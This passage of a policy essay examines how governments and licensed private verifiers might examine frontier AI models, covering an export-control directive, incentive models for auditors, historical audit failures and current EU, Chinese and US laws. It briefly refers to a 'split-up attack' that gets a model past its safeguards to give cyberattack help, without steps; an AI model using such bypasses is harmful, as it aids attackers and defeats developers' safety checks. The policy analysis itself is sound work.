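A company facing an approval system needs to know what it must do, whether its competitors must do the same, why officials ruled against it, when the restriction will end and who can overturn it. The table shows how the three interventions did on each of these points.

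| Test | Directive on Anthropic | GPT-5.6 preview | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None | None | Written, but withheld |
| Equal treatment | Applied to one company, although other models had similar abilities | A request to one company | Reportedly leaves out open-weight models |
| Reasons | None in the letter | None published | Unknown |
| Time limit | "Until further notice" | None announced | Up to 30 days for the review |
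| Appeal | Lawsuit on narrow grounds | No order to challenge | No enforceable rights under the executive order |

Some secrecy about criteria is justified, since developers could game published hacking tests, but the government could publish the kind of finding that would justify a shutdown. After the directive, Anthropic proposed scoring a method of bypassing safeguards by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to discover. Tarn 2's split-up attack would score high on ease of use, since an ordinary user can carry it out, but low on what it adds to existing tools if older models give the same help. With a published scale, Tarnbrook could judge before release whether the flaw was likely to get its model withdrawn, rather than having to guess as it did in June 2026.

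The government can defend its different treatment of the two companies by saying that Anthropic refused a request while OpenAI agreed to one. That might explain why it used a legal order only against Anthropic, but not why models that could reproduce the Amazon findings stayed on sale. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick about this on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They also asked when officials had first contacted Anthropic and whether it had received a chance to fix the problem, points on which Sacks's account and Anthropic's differ.

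The shutdown ended because the two sides reached terms; officials had no deadline. ARI proposes a 72-hour limit on emergency orders, which would have required the government to go to court by 5:21 p.m. on Monday 15 June and then show a judge its evidence, in a closed hearing if necessary.

The legal route actually available was much worse, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the general statute on judicial review of agencies. A challenger has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, not just that the decision was unreasonable. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that officials had exceeded their powers. Lutnick withdrew the directive a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide.

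### Power without a statute

Officials stopped two frontier models three days after their release and obtained a fix in less than three weeks, without any new law. An approval agency would probably not have acted faster. But export controls are poorly suited to this job because they restrict only foreigners' access. The directive cut off domestic attackers only because Anthropic could not adequately check its users' nationality. With better checks, the company could have obeyed the directive while still serving every American, including any criminals who had learned the Amazon technique. A developer that refused to cooperate might also have won in court, leaving the government without this power in a worse emergency.

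The directive also affected companies that did not receive it. Kessler told Congress that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path. OpenAI could lawfully have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, so the government had not licensed the model in the strict sense. But OpenAI had just seen its main competitor go two weeks without its best product, with no sign of when it would return. The result can fairly be called "de facto licensing", but without the published standards and appeals that a licensing statute would normally provide. The accord that six companies signed in September does not provide them either. Courts can strike down unlawful orders but will rarely get to review requests that companies have agreed to.

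## Could private verifiers licensed by the state do the examining?

A government that is short of examiners could license private organisations to examine AI models and their developers. Private verifiers can pay more than a public agency and adopt new methods faster. Published licensing rules would also reduce the kind of private bargaining that followed the June directive. But the government would still need its own experts to notice when a verifier does poor work.

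### How a regulatory market would work

*Regulatory Markets* (2026), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, gives the fullest account of this idea, which they first proposed in 2019. Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate.

Suppose Congress had adopted their plan before Tarnbrook finished Tarn 2. A public agency would first set an outcome, for example that a model must not give ordinary users serious help with a cyberattack. It would not prescribe the tests. Private verifiers would apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. Tarnbrook would have to hire a licensed verifier, but it could choose which one and switch later.

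Suppose Tarnbrook chose a fictional verifier called Pellworth. Pellworth would examine Tarn 2, find the split-up attack and order a repair. It could also fine Tarnbrook if the contract and the government allowed it. The agency would check Pellworth's work, perhaps by attacking models that Pellworth had passed. If too many attacks worked, the agency could attach conditions to Pellworth's licence, suspend it or revoke it. Verifiers would therefore compete on cost and efficiency, but not by lowering the standard.

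Hadfield and Clark think licensed private verifiers would solve two problems. The first is that governments cannot write detailed technical rules fast enough to keep up with AI. The second is with the private standards bodies that governments have turned to instead, whose committees consist largely of engineers from the companies that will use the standards. That arrangement worked for screw threads and steam boilers because people agreed on what the standards should achieve, but they do not agree on what counts as a fair hiring system, and engineers have no special authority to decide it. The public also cannot easily get access to the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards and had to agree not to share them.

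A regulatory market could also work across borders. Several countries could license the same verifier while each kept its own targets, so a developer might need only one examination to sell in all of them. A country that distrusted a verifier's methods could refuse it a licence without negotiating a treaty.

The plan depends on measuring outcomes. For self-driving cars, an agency can count the accidents among each verifier's clients. Outcomes are much harder to measure in Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier models, in which licensed firms would test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Each firm would have to justify "high confidence" that it does not, and a group of government experts would define that standard and revise it as they learned more. Since such attacks are very rare, the experts would have to judge a verifier's methods instead of its results, which takes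 much the same skill as examining the models. The experts could also test verifiers on models with planted flaws, as Marks and colleagues did with their four teams.

### Voluntary versions

Dean Ball proposed a similar but voluntary market in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). A government commission would license several private bodies, and each body would audit the developers that joined it once a year against its own published standards. In return, members would get protection from some lawsuits over what their users do. The audit would cover the whole company, because developers now update their models almost weekly.

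The other important difference is who decides what is safe enough. Hadfield and Clark leave that to the government. Ball's commission would judge whether a private body was competent and independent, but would have no broad power to make rules. The private bodies would write the standards, at least until lawmakers had enough data on real harms to set targets. That protects the scheme from political interference, but private organisations would make the value judgements that Hadfield and Clark want left to elected governments.

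Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification and where Ball was a fellow, took a position between the two. Its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* proposes that a state set the outcomes after consulting the public, and that licensed verifiers work out technical criteria for meeting them. Participation is voluntary, and companies that pass receive a seal of approval. Fathom calls the verifiers IVOs, the name that several laws and bills now use.

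By June 2026 Fathom no longer wanted the whole system to be voluntary. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that examinations for catastrophic risk should be compulsory, but that a voluntary system is enough for other harms to people and property. If every examination were optional, Oxmere could skip them all and release its model before a more careful rival.

### What California dropped

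California's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, started out close to Ball's plan. Under the original version, according to CalMatters' summaries, the attorney general would have appointed private bodies for renewable three-year terms to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from those that fell short. A certificate would have helped the developer in court.

Legislators later removed the certificates and the legal presumption that went with them, and replaced the attorney general with a new state commission. By June 2026 the commission was to have seven members and write two sets of standards, one for complying with state law and a more demanding one for safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

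Amendments to SB 813 on 24 August removed the commission and both sets of standards. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the amended bill on 9 September. The state's Government Operations Agency has until the start of 2028 to write criteria for designating verifiers and procedures for suspending them. Applicants propose their own tests and methods. Once designated, they must report every year on those methods and on any relevant changes in their funding.

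California will therefore judge who is fit to examine AI systems without defining what makes a system safe. This omits the first step of Hadfield and Clark's plan and leaves the agency with no public target for measuring a verifier's results. The agency can still remove a verifier for dishonesty, conflicts of interest, poor security or failing to follow appropriate standards.

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out certain AI audits in California must first register with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors. This law was also weakened before it passed. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it, but the final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit. The agency expected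 an earlier version of the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

### Who must be examined

Only some of the American laws and bills would require anyone to undergo an examination.

| Law or bill | Who must be examined | By whom | How often | For which risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (signed September 2026) | Nobody | Verifiers that the state designates | No set interval | Risks of AI systems and models generally |
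| California AB 1405 (signed September 2026) | Nobody | Auditors on a state register | No set interval | Not specified |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (passed May 2026) | Nobody; companies volunteer | Up to five verifiers that the state approves | No set interval | Risks and harms that the state defines |
| Illinois SB 315 (signed July 2026) | Large frontier developers | Independent auditors, without a state licence | Yearly from 2028 | Catastrophic |
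| Great American AI Act (federal draft, June 2026) | Large frontier developers | Verifiers that CAISI licenses | Twice a year | Catastrophic |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (introduced July 2026) | Very large frontier developers | Verifiers that the Commerce Department licenses | Twice a year | Catastrophic |

California and Illinois have each adopted a different part of the model. California will approve verifiers but won't require anyone to use them. Illinois requires audits by competent auditors who are financially independent of the developer, but it has no scheme for approving those auditors. In Connecticut's pilot, the state does set the standards, but the pilot is small and voluntary.

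Illinois also requires a narrower examination than the federal proposals would. Its auditors must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any important deviations and assess the company's internal controls. An auditor could do all this from Tarnbrook's records without trying the split-up attack. Fathom wants verifiers to test models with their own tools, and reads the Great American AI Act draft as requiring that.

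Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published that draft and then introduced the FRONTIER Act as its successor. The bill comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's plan. Its public standard is that developers adequately mitigate catastrophic risk, and the government can revoke a verifier's licence for poor work, according to Fathom. But "adequate" mitigation is much harder to measure than an accident rate, so much would depend on how officials interpreted the word.

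The bill would cover very few companies. PolicyRisk, a service that tracks legislation, puts the threshold for a very large developer at $5 billion in revenue. If Tarnbrook earned $2 billion, it would need a yearly audit under the Illinois law, which applies above $500 million, but it would not need a federal verifier. Kalkar and colleagues report that the bill would require an assessment every six months, while PolicyRisk lists annual audits. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

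### How to reward a verifier

Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han studied the incentives in such a market in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). They used evolutionary game theory, which assumes that people copy strategies that have worked well for others. In their model, AI companies choose whether to act safely, and private regulators choose whether to invest in detecting unsafe behaviour. The researchers compared two ways for a government to reward the regulators.

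A "bounty" pays a regulator only when it catches a company behaving unsafely. But companies learn to behave well when a careful regulator is watching, so that regulator catches nobody and earns nothing. Regulators then stop investing in their methods, and companies go back to behaving unsafely. A "vigilant" incentive pays the regulator by default and withholds the money if the government finds that it missed something it should have caught. Bova and his colleagues concluded that vigilant incentives give regulators a better reason than bounties do to improve their methods.

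A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the reward is 4 and a careful examination costs the verifier 1. A careful verifier catches every fault and a careless one catches none. The company behaves safely if its verifier is careful and unsafely if not.

| Reward | Careful verifier earns | Careless verifier earns |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant | 3 | 0 |

Under the bounty, being careful costs 1 and brings in nothing. Under the vigilant incentive, a careful verifier receives a reward of 4 and nets 3 after that cost, while a careless one loses its reward.

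But this assumes that the government discovers every miss. Suppose it discovers a miss only with probability *q*. The careless verifier then earns 4 × (1 − *q*) on average. Being careful pays better only if

3 > 4 × (1 − *q*), which means *q* > 1/4.

In general, *q* must exceed the cost of a careful examination divided by the reward. If the reward fell to 2, the government would have to discover more than half of the misses. The vigilant incentive therefore works only if the government can find faults that verifiers miss.

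Verification could also break down if every company behaved safely whatever its verifier did, because a careless verifier would then earn 4 and a careful one only 3. Verifiers would gradually become careless, and eventually a company would take advantage. An agency could counter this by planting flaws so that there was always something to find. Both the published model and this example are theoretical, and neither shows how real AI companies would behave.

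### Does competition lower standards?

Car inspections provide some evidence. New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions against government limits. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues, examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at a considerably higher rate and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

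This is close to what critics fear for AI, because the government set the standard and licensed the inspectors, but customers chose among them. But New York restricted the price of a test, so leniency was one of the few ways a garage could attract business, while AI verifiers could also compete on price and speed. An AI developer also has much more to lose from a hidden fault than a driver does, though it has far more to gain from a quick pass.

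Hadfield and Clark acknowledge the danger, citing the credit rating agencies that gave high marks to bad mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Those agencies had protection from liability for their mistakes, and no government body formally supervised them. Hadfield and Clark propose well-funded public oversight, helped by rival verifiers with a reason to expose one another's cheating. The draft Great American AI Act would provide the supervision, but it would repeat the mistake of protecting verifiers from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct, as Kalkar and colleagues report.

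Ball proposes a harsher deterrent. If the commission revoked a verifier's licence, all of that verifier's clients would lose their legal protection at once. Suppose Tarnbrook and Oxmere both used Pellworth because it was lenient, and Oxmere's model then caused a disaster. If the commission revoked Pellworth's licence, Tarnbrook would lose its protection too, even if it had done nothing wrong. A developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a verifier with careless clients.

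The threat of losing its license becomes less credible as a verifier gains clients, because revocation would disrupt more companies. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large firms were left to audit America's biggest companies. In 2005 one of the four, KPMG, admitted criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters. Prosecutors settled with KPMG rather than try it, and many observers thought they were afraid of losing another large firm. A commission with three AI verifiers would face the same problem. It would need milder penalties that it was willing to use, such as fines, a ban on taking new clients or a compulsory second examination of past work.

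### Are there enough verifiers?

A coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed SB 813 partly because the bill requires no minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independent check of a verifier's methods. It prefers that companies assess their own systems. These groups have an obvious interest in avoiding audits, but their complaint about qualifications is fair, because a state designation will impress customers and courts even if the standard for getting one is low.

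Kalkar and colleagues, who work for organisations that evaluate AI, also say that few people are qualified to do this work, and that evaluators often share friends, careers and ideas about risk with the staff of the companies they examine. Two verifiers could therefore overlook the same problem even if both were financially independent of Tarnbrook. Kalkar and colleagues suggest training a wider range of people and testing evaluators' skills independently, as forensic laboratories do.

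Hadfield and Clark expect demand to create a supply of verifiers. Once a government announces that developers must hire a verifier by a certain date, investors and donors have a reason to fund new ones. That is plausible, and if governments wait for a mature industry before requiring audits, one may never develop. But new firms would at first recruit from the same small group of experts as the developers and the government. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, monitor whether there are enough verifiers, according to PolicyRisk.

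At the frontier, the lack of customers may be a bigger problem than the lack of experts. Khan counts about five American frontier developers. If each were assessed twice a year, there would be ten assessments. If assessing a whole company takes a team of ten specialists 18 weeks, three times the six weeks assumed earlier for a single model, a team that works 45 weeks a year can complete two and a half assessments. The entire market would then need four teams, or 40 people.

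That is a manageable number to recruit, but it would give a competitive industry hardly enough work. If four verifiers shared the five developers, three of them would have only one client each, and would go out of business if they offended that client. The government would have to supervise four verifiers instead of five developers, which would save it almost no work. Hadfield and Clark instead have in mind five or ten verifiers covering perhaps 1,000 companies. They acknowledge that competition may fail where only two or three companies develop a type of AI. Fathom also concedes that a competitive market suits its voluntary tier better than its compulsory one.

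This is a serious objection to the federal bills, which would create a market for verifiers where they have the fewest customers. Verifiers could survive by also working for smaller developers, foreign companies and businesses that use AI. Without that extra work, a single public examiner might be simpler for catastrophic risks, and it could hire private specialists on contract.

### Catastrophic or everyday harms?

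Kalkar and colleagues object that everyday harms will go unexamined. They add that the focus on catastrophe lets frontier developers shape the questions verifiers ask, while the businesses and public bodies that use AI lack the evidence they need. They want verifiers to look at matters such as reliability, accessibility and effects on workers where people use the systems. In a survey they cite, 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one part of the business.

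The case for starting with catastrophic risks is that one failure could kill many people, which courts and existing laws cannot undo. Most everyday uses also carry little risk, and examining them all would waste the time of scarce experts. Kalkar and colleagues agree that many uses need no outside verifier. They would have lawmakers decide which uses need one, based on criteria such as how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and whether those people can contest a decision.

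Fathom's compromise would make checks compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for the rest, so it relies on customers to demand verification of everyday products. That should work when the customer bears the harm, as a bank does if a model leaks its data. But the recruitment firm suffers little if its ranking is unfair, and the applicants have no say in which system it buys. Their position is much like that of strangers who might be injured by a cyberattack, although the harm is smaller, so there is a good case for compulsory checks on this kind of use too.

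A regulatory market would also suit hiring better than frontier safety. There are many employers and software suppliers, so a verifier could lose a client and stay in business. Unfair rankings happen often enough to measure, and an agency could check a verifier's work by testing a sample of its clients' systems.

Verifiers would still need information from companies further up the chain. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency depended on an outside contractor for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency could not provide it completely or on time, which delayed later audits. A verifier examining the recruitment firm could have the same trouble getting information from Tarnbrook. To prevent this kind of problem, Kalkar and colleagues want the law to make developers share the information an examination requires,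 while protecting trade secrets.

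## Who should choose and pay the verifier?

Even a verifier whose licence shows it is competent may depend on the company it examines. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that under the main American proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers. The six companies that have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December will do the same.

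### Future fees and the risk of getting caught

Suppose Pellworth earns $2 million a year in profit from examining Tarnbrook and hopes to keep the contract for five years. It suspects that the split-up attack works on Tarn 2, but confirming this would take another $1 million of testing. If Pellworth reports the flaw, Tarnbrook has a 50% chance of switching to a more lenient verifier. Confirming and reporting the flaw would therefore cost Pellworth an average of $5 million in lost profits, plus the $1 million for testing.

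If Pellworth passes the model and the government later finds out, Pellworth loses $20 million in fines and other business. Call the probability of discovery *q*. Honesty pays better only if

20 × *q* > 6, which means *q* > 30%.

If an independent body assigns Pellworth to Tarnbrook and fixes the fee, Tarnbrook can no longer switch verifiers, so the $5 million loss disappears. Pellworth could still save $1 million by skipping the extra tests, so honesty pays better only if *q* is above 5%. Assigning verifiers makes it much easier to keep them honest, but someone still has to recheck part of their work.

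An unpaid evaluator can face similar pressure, because it needs the developer to invite it back. So it matters who chooses the evaluator as well as who pays.

Carbon offsets suggest how common the problem may be. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) describes a study of 95 projects that earlier research had found to significantly overstate their climate benefits. Of the auditors approved by Verra, the largest registry of such projects, and still active at the end of 2024, 64% had validated at least one of the 95. According to REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*, Verra replied that the critics had relied on research that worked backward from its conclusion. The 64% figure does not measure how often auditors get things wrong, because a large firm may have validated one bad project among hundreds of sound ones. It also does not show that the payment arrangement caused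 the errors, which would take an experiment.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Most of the plants chose and paid a private auditor. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, could strike off any that filed false reports, and barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, a plant could reportedly buy an audit for $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the pollution readings.

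Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy together with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
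- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 50% more per audit than the least accurate quarter.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

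Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to file a false reading of this kind. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better firms taking part.

The plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as 28%. This result is less secure than the result on honest reporting. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power more than 70%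 of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was only slightly too high.

The trial cannot show which part of the package mattered most, since every plant in the new system got all of it. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor can pocket a generous fee and invent the readings if nobody rechecks them, and an assigned auditor can demand extra money for a good report if the price isn't fixed. They tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

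Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. But by 2019 it had still not introduced the on-site repeat checks, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which supported the trial. Software can assign auditors at almost no cost, whereas repeat checks need people and may annoy the existing auditors. In the Pellworth example, leaving out the repeat checks would push *q* towards zero, and the verifier would again gain by skipping the work.

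India's 2025 national environment audit rules are also incomplete. They provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire auditors themselves, and that the government has left the payment arrangements to later guidelines.

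### Credit ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, investment banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could try another. The three largest agencies' combined annual revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

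The Senate found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's knew in 2006 that many risky mortgages were going unpaid, but continued to rate securities based on those mortgages as safe investments for another six months (HousingWire, *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*). In 2007 and 2008, Moody's downgraded 36,346 slices of complex securities, nearly a third of which had carried its top rating (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009, *The Credit Rating Crisis*).

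Payment was not the only cause. Kane (2020), an official at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), notes that a Senate report also blamed mathematical models based on inadequate data. Paying the agencies from a pool would not have improved the models. But Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, which is hard to explain by bad models alone.

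After the crisis, Congress considered taking the choice away from the banks, and in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 it told the SEC to study a system that would assign a rating agency to each new complex security. In December 2012 the SEC recommended a roundtable as the next step, according to the law firm Orrick, but the SEC never introduced the system. Congress did create an office to supervise the agencies, but issuers still choose and pay them. Lawmakers would probably find it easier to separate AI developers from verifiers now, before both have built their businesses around private contracts.

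### Breast implants

Changing who pays the verifier would not have been enough in the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants. European law required a private certifier to approve the company's quality system, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland.

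TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In that period it never inspected the implants or the company's business records, which might have shown how little approved silicone PIP was buying. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it too. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the European Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. An honest certifier with no financial worries could have followed the same routine and missed the fraud. The European Union has since required unannounced visits at least once every five years.

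An AI verifier would be in much the same position if it read Tarnbrook's procedures and tested a copy of Tarn 2 that the company had prepared. It would need the power to choose its own samples, such as the version that customers use.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers check designs on the agency's behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than most officials do, but the manufacturer pays their salaries and decides on their promotions.

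Both 737 MAX crashes involved flight-control software that could repeatedly push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, a delay that Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. The House committee that investigated the crashes found that several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of this result, but none told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded reported potential undue pressure.

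The FAA also knew too little about the software to see that it needed a closer look. Delegation reduced the agency's work, but its own engineers still had to understand the aircraft to supervise the delegates properly. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each employee a manufacturer picks as a delegate, and made it illegal for the manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with the delegates' work. If an AI agency let Tarnbrook's testers sign off on Tarn 2, the testers would need similar protection.

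### Four arrangements for AI

| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | An independent administrator | Developers, through compulsory fees | Few verifiers to choose from |
| Overseer modelled on the PCAOB | The developer | The developer pays the verifier, plus a fee for the overseer | The verifier still wants to keep its client |
| Review ordered by a regulator | The regulator or the developer | The developer | Usually starts only after a warning sign |
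| Public examiner | The government | Taxpayers or developers | Recruitment and political pressure |

Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund, into which developers would pay compulsory fees in advance. An administrator independent of both developers and verifiers would choose a verifier for each developer. Verifiers would submit plans, and the administrator would reject any verifier that lacked the necessary skills or security, then compare the rest on price. Tarnbrook could object to a verifier with a documented conflict of interest, such as a financial tie to Oxmere, but could not pick a replacement.

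The cost would be small for frontier companies. Four teams of ten specialists, at the earlier assumption of $500,000 per specialist, would cost $20 million a year and carry out ten assessments. Repeating two of the assessments in full would add $4 million. Five developers would then pay an average of $4.8 million each, before administrative costs.

A voluntary fund would be quicker to set up because it needs no legislation. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content the company removes, is funded by a trust that Meta set up with an initial $130 million. The trust protects board members from dismissal by the company, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust.

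Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to supervise the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Public companies and brokers must fund it, and the SEC approves its budget. But each company still chooses and pays its own auditor, which makes the PCAOB a weaker model for AI verification than it first appears. In 2023 the PCAOB's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors pick many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A similar board for AI would raise the chance of catching careless work by Pellworth, but Tarnbrook would still control Pellworth's future fees.

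Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a "skilled person" review of a company it regulates. Either the authority or the company appoints the reviewer, and the company pays. An AI regulator with a similar power could order a review of only the split-up attack if customers reported it. This would take less time than a full audit and expose fewer secrets, but it would not help with a flaw that nobody outside Tarnbrook had noticed.

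Public examiners don't depend on the companies they examine for business. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine American auditing systems and found that public bodies do more of the auditing when information is sensitive, risks are uncertain, claims are expensive to verify and outsiders could suffer serious harm. Frontier AI fits this description well. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies directly involved in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals. They would leave most governance and security audits, as well as tests through the public interface, to private firms under public supervision. Their study describes how governments divide the work, but they did not measure which systems work best.

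They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff, who would be hard to recruit. India's state pollution boards have had trouble filling posts even in an established field. Mongabay-India reports that 5,671 of their 11,562 posts were vacant in 2025. Industry fees can at least cover the salaries, as they have helped do for American drug reviewers since 1992.

Independence can also conflict with speed and confidentiality. Leading developers release a model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so choosing a new verifier for each model would use up much of the time available for testing. Frequent rotation would also expose Tarnbrook's secrets to more people, some of whom might examine Oxmere the following year. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year in fields where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. For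 AI, a fund could appoint a verifier for perhaps three years and guarantee its fee for the whole period.

A compulsory pooled fund looks best for routine examinations because it removes the main temptation and can still match verifiers to the work. Public examiners should handle tests that need classified knowledge and recheck a sample of the private verifiers' work. A regulator could keep the power to order special reviews in emergencies. AI Frontiers proposes giving the job to insurers instead, who would lose their own money if they misjudged a risk.

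### From smoke readings to AI tests

Gujarat's auditors measured well-defined quantities with standard equipment. If an auditor and a college engineer tested the same chimneys ten days apart and their results repeatedly differed by a lot in the same direction, the auditor was probably cheating. But two honest teams can disagree about Tarn 2 because one thought of a better attack. If the fund cut a verifier's pay for every disagreement, verifiers would protect themselves by all running the same familiar tests.

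Paying verifiers for accuracy therefore suits only the parts of an AI examination that have a right answer. A second team can check whether Pellworth ran the tests it reported, whether a successful attack works again and whether the filter logs are complete. For the rest, Kalkar and colleagues would pay verifiers for carrying out an approved plan and documenting any changes, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

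Random assignment is also less useful with four verifiers than with the 34 to 42 audit firms that worked in the Gujarat trial each year. A small market may have one advantage, because a verifier's reputation matters more when everyone knows each other. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge this but add that American experience suggests reputation is not enough without public oversight.

There is no evidence that AI evaluators invent results as Gujarat's auditors did, and METR's criticism of Anthropic suggests that at least some are willing to offend a developer. The trial is better evidence of what could happen once examinations become compulsory and companies that never wanted one look for the evaluator who will pass them at the lowest price. The Gujarat design would probably work best for everyday uses of AI such as hiring, where a second team could rerun the same job applications and compare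 the results.

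## What do European, Chinese and US state laws already require of AI companies?

European law treats recruitment software as high-risk but will let most suppliers check their own products. Chinese officials test chatbots before the public can use them. California and New York let developers write their own safety rules and hold them to those rules. In all three systems, the company starts by documenting how it controls risk, but the systems differ in who assesses the document and whether the company must wait for that assessment before releasing anything.

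| Law | What the company writes | Who judges it before release | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical file and declaration of conformity | Usually the company, sometimes an outside certifier | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Risk assessment, usually with a safety framework | The company, in some cases with outside evaluators | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
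| Chinese rules on generative AI | Security self-assessment and algorithm filing | Provincial and national officials | In force since August 2023 |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework and transparency reports | The company | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework and transparency reports | The company | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### Who awards the CE mark

Suppose the recruitment firm builds a tool on Tarn 2 that ranks job applicants, and sells it to employers in the EU. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes the firm the tool's "provider" and therefore responsible for showing that the tool complies. A high-risk system needs a process for managing risks, suitable data, automatic logs, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and security. Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a system meets these requirements.

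For hiring, education, credit and most other listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its quality-management system against the Act, compares its technical documentation with each requirement, and confirms that it built the tool as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and enters it in an EU database. No outsider has to test whether the tool's rankings are fair. In ISO/IEC's terms this is a declaration, although many buyers will probably mistake the mark for a certificate.

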